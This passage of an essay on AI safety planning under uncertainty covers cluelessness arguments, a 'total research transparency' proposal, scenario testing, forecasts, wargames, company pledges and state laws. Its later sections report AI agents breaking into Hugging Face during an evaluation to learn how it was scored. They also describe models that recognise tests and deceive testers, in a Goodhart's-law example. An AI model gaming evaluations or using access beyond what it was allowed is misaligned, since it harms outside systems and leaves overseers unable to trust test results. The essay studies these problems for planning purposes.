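| Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it should come first. | Oppose funding |
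| Opposition would alienate the scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safer. | Work with them instead |

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the list ends there. The table makes the problem look a little worse than it is, because each consideration adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. A planner could weigh all seven instead of acting only on the last, but would need to know how strong each one is.

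He suggests that such reversals are rarer in private life because billions of people have tried to raise a healthy family or have a good career, and others have learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering the long-term future.

### Simple cluelessness, complex cluelessness and unawareness

Moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday could change who meets whom and eventually lead to the birth of a dictator, or just as easily prevent one. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, calls this kind of ignorance "simple" and argues that it is harmless, because people can treat the two possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

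In "complex" cases, people have reasons to expect good effects and other reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. For example, restricting exports of AI chips may slow a rival country down, but may also push it to build a chip industry that nobody else can control. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even simple cases a problem, but AI planners face complex cases whether or not that argument is right.

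A further difficulty is *unawareness*. Planners can't list everything that superintelligence might lead to, whereas someone rolling a die can list all six possible results. The possibilities planners do list are very broad. "AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. Other possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might have wanted to hasten superintelligence so that it could prevent nuclear war, and could not have assigned a probability to the danger they were missing.

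### The argument in premises

DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, builds a sceptical argument on unawareness. Applied to waystations, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The effects on the end state, and on everything after it, matter far more than the nearer ones. One step is therefore better than another only if there is reason to expect its total effects to be better.
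2. Those effects run through many channels that people understand only roughly or have not thought of.
3. The evidence about these channels does not fix even a rough probability that the step will help. Reasonable estimates range from help to harm, and choosing one of them would be arbitrary.
4. So nobody has shown that any waystation is better than another.

The conclusion applies only to people who judge a step by its effects on everyone, however distant, and it does not mean that all waystations are equally good or that nothing matters. DiGiovanni points out that these people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

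### Total research transparency

The plan in *AI 2040* for an agreement between the United States and China includes a step that is unusually hard to classify as helpful or harmful. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Companies would have to show the public nearly all their research on the most advanced AI, including algorithms, code and experiments in progress.

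The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep trained models secret, since a stolen model could go straight into a covert project. Research would take place in special data centres that let out only about one megabyte of data a second, too little for anyone to smuggle out a large model quickly. Anybody could buy computing time there and run the same experiments as the companies' staff. A public record would show everything that went in or out.

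The plan compares this with three alternatives and roughly estimates how much of the new algorithmic progress would leak under each. Its writers say they are not security experts.

| Policy | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors on site, with edited reports for the public | 47% |
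| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with the outside | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there is none | Not applicable |

Nearly half of the algorithms would leak even under filtered transparency, mainly because researchers would go home with the ideas in their heads. Total transparency would raise that share by only 20 percentage points, but it would leak almost five times as much as algorithmic security. Total transparency could therefore be better than one alternative and worse than another.

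#### Reasons to expect that it would help

Total transparency would make it easier for rivals to trust each other, because a country that wanted to cheat would have to guess what thousands of strangers might look for in the records, instead of outwitting a small group of overworked auditors as it would under the other arrangements.

Regulation would probably improve as well. The people who know most about the latest models work for the companies that governments want to regulate. If outsiders had the same information, they could check a company's argument that its model is safe.

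A staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence about preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify in advance why each question to the companies was relevant, which left no room to find dangers that nobody had thought of. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

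With less to gain from racing, companies might also keep AI's reasoning in words that people can read, as many researchers want. A more efficient but unreadable method would give a company little advantage if it had to share the method immediately. Openness would also make it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to its developer or to a government.

#### Reasons to expect that it would do harm

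Published methods could help covert projects, and one reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that they could also make freely available models dangerous. The same reader thought companies would still race, because whoever finds a method first can use it first. If companies could not keep their results private, they might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

Another reader observed that governments could not reverse the policy, because a published method can't be made secret again, whereas a secret one can still be published later. To address worries about leaks, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* relies mainly on preventing companies from developing dangerous algorithms. That works only if regulators recognise a dangerous algorithm before anyone finishes developing it.

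#### What would settle the sign

According to the plan, the choice depends mostly on whether bad regulation or covert projects are the greater danger, and bad regulation is the greater one. Suppose filtered transparency carries a 20 percent risk that bad regulation leads to disaster and an independent 5 percent risk that a covert project does. The chance of avoiding both is 76 percent (0.8 × 0.95). Total transparency might lower the first risk to between 10 and 18 percent and raise the second to between 6 and 15 percent. The table shows the chance of avoiding both disasters at the ends of those ranges.

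| | Covert projects: 6% risk | Covert projects: 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad regulation: 10% risk** | 84.6% | 76.5% |
| **Bad regulation: 18% risk** | 77.1% | 69.7% |

On these invented numbers, total transparency could add almost 9 points or subtract about 6. If new evidence showed that the risk from covert projects would be at most 7 percent, the policy would help even on the most pessimistic view of regulation. Several kinds of evidence could narrow the ranges:

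- **Copying.** Researchers with few chips could try to reproduce recent secret methods from a written description. If they usually failed, publication would help covert projects less.
- **Leaks under secrecy.** Companies could report how long their best ideas stayed secret in the past. If rivals usually had them within months, filtering would protect little.
- **Finding violations.** Auditors and outsiders could search the same records for planted violations. If outsiders found many more, openness would be worth more.
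- **Old models.** Testers could retrain a freely available model with the newest methods and see how dangerous it became.

Nobody appears to have done all this. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, AI Futures Project says it still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies. Such tests would cover only the channels people have thought of, but governments would still learn a good deal from them about the next ten or twenty years, when most of the known dangers would arise.

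### Using best guesses anyway

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the contest drew 76 essays, but the three judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the result is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

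Many critics deny the third premise. They argue that planners have to do something, so planners should use their best estimate even if it is poor. In the transparency example, the midpoint of the range is a gain of about 1 point, which favours openness.

DiGiovanni answers that having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over the other. The midpoint is also sensitive to the estimates used. Raising the upper estimate of the risk from covert projects from 15 to 20 percent turns the midpoint into a loss of about 1 point.

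One of the winning essays, by Magnus Vinding, proposes degrees of preference instead of a yes or no. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by half their combined width. A score above 1 means that the ranges do not overlap. If filtered transparency is fixed at 76 percent, total transparency scores about 0.15, a very weak preference. A judge objected that the ends of the ranges are too vague even for this measure, and the score in the example does turn negative when the highest covert risk rises to 20 percent. But the method would work for steps with scores large enough that small changes in the guesses would not reverse them.

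Another argument for exact estimates is that people without them can be led into a loss. A government that can't rank openness against secrecy might trade openness with good auditors for secrecy, and later trade secrecy for openness with bad auditors. It would see nothing wrong with either trade but would end up worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must ignore their earlier choices when they make later ones. A government that remembers what it gave up can refuse the second trade.

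Critics also point out that people judge many everyday decisions well without knowing all the consequences. DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday life better and learn from their mistakes. He thinks a comparison becomes impossible when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that people can sometimes make reasonable judgments about very hard questions, and that it is too early to give up. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it does not show that today's estimates are reliable. AI planners' decisions are somewhere between everyday decisions and impossible comparisons. Planners know a fair amount about how companies respond to inspections, but almost nothing about how a society with superintelligence would develop.

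### States that help almost any later plan

A second group of critics accepts that the channels are unknown but argues that this doesn't matter for some waystations. Peace, knowledge and good institutions, much like MacAskill's societal primary goods, might help whatever happens. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but could have guessed that peace and wisdom were worth promoting. These critics dispute the second premise by claiming that most channels, including the unknown ones, lead in the same direction.

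Sceptics answer that knowledge and power also help people with bad aims. Technological progress since 1800 made factory farming possible. People worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and their colleagues still disagree about whether this made the world safer. Saving money for wiser successors has the same weakness. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion of Mogensen's paper, raises the question of why those successors would be any less clueless, and notes that extra resources would make their mistakes larger.

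Transparency is a good test of this reply because its supporters make the same claim for it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* counts "unknown unknowns" among the benefits, since an informed public would cope better with problems nobody has foreseen. That is plausible for information about what a model can do, but less so for instructions on how to build one, which also help whoever causes the problems. The reply therefore works better for particular kinds of knowledge than for knowledge in general.

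### Effects that cancel out

If planners have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, perhaps they should treat both as equally likely and decide based on the known effects alone. This extends Greaves's solution for simple cases to complex ones. This too means rejecting the third premise, because it sets the probability that the unknown effects are good at one half.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects do more good or harm is different from knowing that they cancel out. If planners discovered that published methods can make old models dangerous, they would suspect that publication had other dangers of the same kind, and the unknown effects would no longer seem to cancel out. It would be a strange coincidence if those effects had exactly canceled out before the discovery.

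A small advantage is enough to decide between two equal options, but it may not be enough when the difference in their value is uncertain. If total transparency and filtered transparency were exactly equal, a 1-point bonus for one would make it the better choice. If the difference between them could be anywhere from −6 to +9 points, the same bonus would only shift that range to −5 to +10, and planners still couldn't tell which was better.

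This answer is convincing where planners have specific reasons on both sides, as they do with transparency, but weaker for effects in the very distant future that nobody can connect to the choice. For those effects, treating help and harm as equally likely seems no more arbitrary than it does when choosing the date of a meeting.

### Acting on nearer and better-known effects

The remaining reply, called *bracketing*, is to deny the first premise. A planner sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. Total effects still matter on this view, but effects that nobody can assess give no reason for or against a step.

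Deciding how to group the effects is difficult because people can choose the grouping that supports the conclusion they prefer. A supporter of transparency could say that outsiders would clearly catch more violations, and put every other effect in the unknown group. An opponent could instead treat only what covert projects would learn as clear, and put the rest in the unknown group.

Some philosophers avoid this by asking about each person separately. In one version, an action is better if, as far as planners can tell, it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that an essay defending an approach of this kind moved one judge somewhat towards it. But the judge doubted that it would give much guidance, because an action such as donating to prevent malaria probably helps some people in the far future and harms others.

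Bracketing would lead many people who care about the far future to work on present problems instead. It would change AI planning less, because an AI takeover in the next ten years would harm people alive now. Even if planners count only those people, they still can't tell from the ranges in the example whether transparency would protect them.

### If the objection partly succeeds

One commenter on DiGiovanni's essay proposed ignoring the problem, on the grounds that planners lose nothing by carrying on. If the argument is wrong, they should do what they already thought best, and if it is right, no other action is better. This works for planners who have no other reasons to consider. But planners who would have to deceive the public to carry out their plan do lose something, because honesty is a reason against the plan even if the argument is right.

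Planners can also state how far ahead their claims reach. The objection is strongest against claims about the whole future of the universe. The claim that better security makes the theft of dangerous models less likely before 2035 is much easier to defend, and someone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover in that period may not need to claim much more.

Some options can be ruled out without knowing the odds. For example, the funder's equal split between the treaty and automated research beat verification and security on both sets of odds. Tossing a coin between them does so too, even if half the money would not achieve half the result:

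| | First set of odds | Second set of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the treaty and automated research | 55.75 | 53.5 |
| Verification and security | 53.5 | 52 |

Another winning essay in the competition uses this reasoning to reject any option that isn't the best under at least one plausible set of odds. A judge admired the argument but pointed out that a remaining option may be best under one set and terrible under another. The argument also requires planners to know which sets are plausible. Verification and security would become options again if it were likely enough that alignment is hard and time is short.

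When planners cannot tell whether a step helps or harms, it makes sense to begin with a version they can still reverse. Governments could start with filtered transparency and publish more if the tests went well, but they could not take back what they had already published. The METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence expects that the world will have to settle for something like this anyway, because total transparency would make companies lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States lose much of its lead. Companies would keep competing for secret methods while governments waited to publish more, but governments could limit this harm by first publishing what outsiders need to judge a model's safety and withholding the instructions for building one.

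## Testing a plan before and while it is carried out

Starting with a reversible version of a policy helps only if planners learn that it is failing while they can still reverse it. Someone running Weiss's job-training course could count how many trainees found work and improve the course for the next group. AI safety planners cannot wait to see whether the first superintelligence is safe, so they have to test the earlier links in their theory of change, on paper before the plan starts and against events once it is under way.

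### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone who recommends a policy test it by trying to write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do. If the writer can't finish the story without something implausible happening, the policy has a problem.

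| Flaw | Example | What goes wrong in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights (appeals to values nobody opposes) | Many nations should develop human-level AI together, democratically | The writer can't say what anyone would actually do |
| Bad analogies | Retrain workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to human-level AI | China catches up a year later, and nobody has decided how to use that year |
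| Optimistic assumptions | Countries sign a safety agreement and keep it | Countries that would otherwise be racing look for ways out |
| Inconsistency | Pause before AI outperforms human programmers | The pause needs verification technology that doesn't exist yet |
| Missing the main problem | Make developers liable for harm | A developer two months ahead of China isn't sure its AI is aligned, and a possible lawsuit hardly affects whether it goes on |

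The inconsistency was in the group's draft of *AI 2040*. The group added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story, and this became one of its present-day priorities.

A supporter of liability could answer that it is meant to address criminals' misuse of AI in a world where courts still work. AI Futures Project accepts this kind of answer because the two sides can then argue about which future is more likely. For a modest policy, the writer should look for a story in which the policy matters and ask how much they had to change the most likely future to write it.

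A funder of chip verification could test its plan by writing a story of how it would unfold. In the story, researchers finish a working method in 2028 and officials thank them, but nobody proposes a treaty. To continue, the writer has to invent a reason for governments to want one, perhaps a frightening accident. The funder would then know that the plan also needs someone with a draft treaty ready when the accident happens.

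Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a construction contract, which rules out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which one to accept. A reader objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs. The group allows actors to work against their own interests if the writer explains why. But nobody can predict a whim, so it makes sense to write several stories in which leaders behave differently.

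Detail also makes a story feel more likely than it is, although every added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. A writer who has spent months on one story may forget to check the many other ways the policy might succeed. AI Futures Project considers this perhaps the biggest risk of the method and recommends writing many scenarios. One suitable set is *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, which describes five contrasting futures and deliberately leaves out any new UK policy so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

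### What the writers want and what they expect

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on *AI 2040*, calls it an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which events its writers want and which they only expect. For example, the handoff in 2040 could be the best outcome the writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a slower handoff. Mowshowitz says the writers would too, which supports Ngo's point because readers couldn't have learned this from the story.

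Séb Krier, who formerly worked for the British government, adds that a writer can easily build a story around a favoured outcome, and that the detail makes it look more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the writers wish they had separated their aims from their expectations better. They published a supplement on their assumptions partly for this reason, but they think the problem is inherent in the scenario format. They still prefer scenarios to ordinary policy papers, which they say usually make no real claims about the future. They also disagree that a coherent story is easy to write, because ideas they liked kept conflicting with other parts of the plan.

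That is a good defence against the charge that anything can be made to look coherent, but it doesn't answer Ngo, because a consistent story can still leave readers unsure what its writers recommend. This matters when events depart from the story. If the United States and China have no deal by 2030, the writers may have misjudged what China would accept, or Washington may never have offered a deal. Only the misjudgement would count against the plan. Writers could avoid much of this confusion by marking each important event as wanted, expected, or included only to fill a gap in the story.

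### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome both if a milestone is reached and if it isn't. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute used such forecasts to look for events that would change people's minds about AI. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Even a dramatic event scored poorly if they thought it would almost certainly not happen.

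The best question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34 percent of the maximum. Popular questions on forecasting sites did much worse. One about "superalignment success" scored 0.28 percent, and one about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13 percent. These forecasters would therefore have had little reason to watch for success at either, but there were only eight of them and they were already fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts found questions about alignment more informative.

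A milestone can also be informative without being useful. For example, alignment might be equally likely to be easy or hard, and a particular milestone might make no difference to the outcome either way.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the milestone | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a good outcome, with or without it | 90% | 30% |

A good outcome is then 78 percent likely if developers reach the milestone and 42 percent likely if they don't. Paying for the milestone would still achieve nothing, because reaching it is only a sign that alignment is easy. To avoid mistaking the 36-point difference for the effect of the milestone, a funder should compare the chances of a good outcome with and without funding if a coin toss decided whether to pay for the work. The result of the toss wouldn't depend on whether alignment is easy.

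The institute's results raised the same problem. Its experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freeze the assets of 1 percent of a country's people for over a year. A reader pointed out that such an event might both reveal that AI is dangerous and frighten governments into making it safer. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its studies, the warning involved many deaths or great damage, and worried participants expected the risk to fall afterwards.

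Such forecasts can be checked in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, brought the estimate back close to 0.3 percent, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. Forecasters had not expected AI to reach these capabilities before 2030, but it already had some of them.

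Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomized trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with or without AI. AI helped less than most of them had predicted. Novices without AI also did worse than expected, with 7 percent completing three core tasks against a median forecast of 12 percent. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more. Even so, an AI that passes a hard virology test doesn't necessarily make a beginner dangerous, and a policy triggered by the test alone could take effect too early.

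Forecasts about the end state will be settled too late to correct a plan. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which takes forecasts from the public, will stay open until July 2100. Planners can learn only from nearer events, such as those that will be settled by 2030.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or officials in an imagined crisis. Each player pursues their own side's interests, so they often find moves that someone writing alone would miss.

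*Intelligence Rising* is a game about an AI race between the United States, China and their technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In almost all of them, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of delaying for safety. No team took it, though many players knew about AI risk and those playing companies had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

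Agreements between countries sometimes collapsed when players discovered that others had deceived them. States that were behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system, because they feared being dominated afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a treaty guaranteeing each state's independence once such a system exists is often necessary for a good ending. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, even though those companies often worked in secret.

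These results don't show how often real companies would refuse to delay. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and they were less comfortable playing China. The rules encouraged competition, and the findings rest on three facilitators' recollections. Even if the games were a fair sample of real decisions, about 40 refusals in a row would be consistent with companies delaying up to 7 percent of the time. The games do show that awareness of the danger isn't enough, so a plan that relies on a company's restraint has to explain why that company's leaders would behave differently from the players.

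Exercises with real officials can reveal existing gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played the role of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, so whatever leverage the government had over the first developer no longer helped.

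Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a similar exercise four times with participants playing American security officials. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents were behind a massive cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and they said the United States had no plan for such an attack. In ten runs of another exercise in the series, about an AI-designed virus, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that the advice of 119 participants depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely helps people make biological weapons or changes the threat altogether. Identifying such judgements helps planners choose what to research before a crisis.

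### OpenAI's automated researchers

Events have already tested some intermediate goals. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, mainly by building an automated alignment researcher. It promised the team working on this 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that the team had never received the promised share.

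The plan thus failed at its first step, getting the resources, three years before the deadline. Outsiders could have noticed sooner if OpenAI had published how much computing power the team was getting. The failure is weak evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, since OpenAI hardly tried this version of it.

OpenAI's later goals have gone better. It said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". But the intern and the automated AI researcher planned for March 2028 are meant for AI research in general, while the 2023 goal was an automated *alignment* researcher.

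The published results measure capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Agents that scored high on such tasks would speed up safety research, but they would speed up all other AI research too. A high score also doesn't show whether the agents can tell that a new model is dangerous.

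OpenAI tests alignment separately, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. A safety milestone would have to be based on something else, such as how many planted errors the agents find in a safety report, or how much of the company's computing power goes to alignment.

### Pledges to pause

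At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits. Anthropic had similarly promised in 2023 to pause training if its models outpaced its safety measures.

Such thresholds have changed how companies release models. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons, so it released the model with the stricter security and filters it had planned for that threshold. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. About two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards.

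Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026) that Anthropic had given up its promise to stop training, reasoning that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) allowed further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version rates a model's capabilities instead of its risk after safeguards. A model rated "critical" needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

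By December 2026 OpenAI had rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, critical for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, after both models, with their safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra is still available to the public. This may comply with the current rules, since OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. But the critical rating did not halt development, even if some people expected in 2023 that it would.

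Both companies kept the parts of their pledges that let them go on selling models and loosened the parts that would have made them stop. The players of *Intelligence Rising* behaved similarly. A planner who relies on such a pledge should therefore ask what a company will have to give up to keep it once the threshold is reached, and who could enforce it.

### Three state laws

American states have made some of these promises legal duties. The details below on New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

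| Law | Main duties of large developers | What it could make possible | Seen by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Outsiders can hold a company to its own rules, and officials learn from incidents | In force since January 2026; the state's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027 |
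| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Officials hear of danger sooner | Registration is open; the duties begin in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year | Somebody other than the developer checks whether it keeps its promises | The law takes effect in January 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

All three laws are successes as milestones, because legislators passed them. Whether they are waystations depends on what people do with the information. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company writes that framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change with a justification. The law therefore makes a retreat like Anthropic's visible but does not prevent it.

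An incident in July 2026 also showed the limits of California's SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The law had been in force for six months, but it gives California no power to stop a dangerous test. It also counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone is injured or killed, so a break-in that harms only computers can fall outside that part of the definition. California sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*.

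The European officials relied on the developer's own account, and the Illinois law addresses that weakness. The law needs competent, independent auditors, who are scarce. The first audits are due in the same year as OpenAI's automated AI researcher, so they may come too late to influence how the company builds it. A useful early sign would be a developer changing a decision because of an auditor's finding or an incident report.

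### When a measure becomes a target

A measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it (Goodhart's law). Suppose a model deceives its testers in 20 percent of trials, and the developer trains it until the figure is 1 percent. If half the improvement came from the model learning to recognise tests, it would still deceive ordinary users about 10 percent of the time.

AI makes this problem worse because the system being measured can also affect the measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

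Planners can keep a measure reliable for longer by keeping some tests secret, replacing tests often, and comparing the results with how systems behave in ordinary use. They can also leave some measures out of company targets and bonuses, so that nobody is rewarded for distorting them.

### When a real success brings the end state no closer

An accurate measure can still mislead, because reaching a goal doesn't always bring the end state closer. The distance that matters, in Carlsmith's terms, is between the capability frontier and the safety range. Suppose the frontier advances by 10 points a year and the range by 6, so the frontier gains 4 points a year on the range. If automated researchers double both speeds, the range advances by 12 points a year, but the frontier gains 8 points a year on it. Reports on the programme would show progress in safety work even though the overall situation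 was getting worse twice as fast as before.

A milestone for safety progress should include a comparison with capability. For example, a developer could report whether its methods for catching a deceptive AI work as well on its newest model as they did on the previous one.

### What to write down in advance

Planners can nearly always explain a disappointment afterwards. To make a theory of change testable, they have to commit themselves beforehand. The funder of chip verification might write this:

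| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The next event and its date | By the end of 2028, inspectors in a trial find 95 percent of deliberately hidden chips |
| Its chance with and without the plan | 60 percent with the grant, 20 percent without |
| The assumption it tests | Researchers can build a method that covers most of the chips that matter |
| What it should make easier | At least one major government starts talks within two years |
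| What would count as failure | The inspectors miss a store of chips large enough for a dangerous project |
| The response and its deadline | Move the money to another plan by mid-2029, while that plan still has time to work |
| Who judges | Testers who hide the chips themselves and don't depend on the grant |

Writing down the probabilities also shows how much a disappointing result should change the funder's confidence. Suppose the funder is 60 percent sure that governments avoid a treaty mainly because they can't check on each other. If that is right, a working method for checking has a 50 percent chance of leading to talks within two years. If it is wrong, the chance is 10 percent. Two years without talks should lower the funder's confidence from 60 to 45 percent, which is a reason to look for other obstacles but not to abandon the plan. If talks do begin, confidence should rise to 88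 percent.

Planners should also record when they change their minds. Kokotajlo had revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. Because he had given an earlier estimate, listeners could ask why he had changed it. A planner who had only called the plan "promising" could keep calling it that whatever happened.
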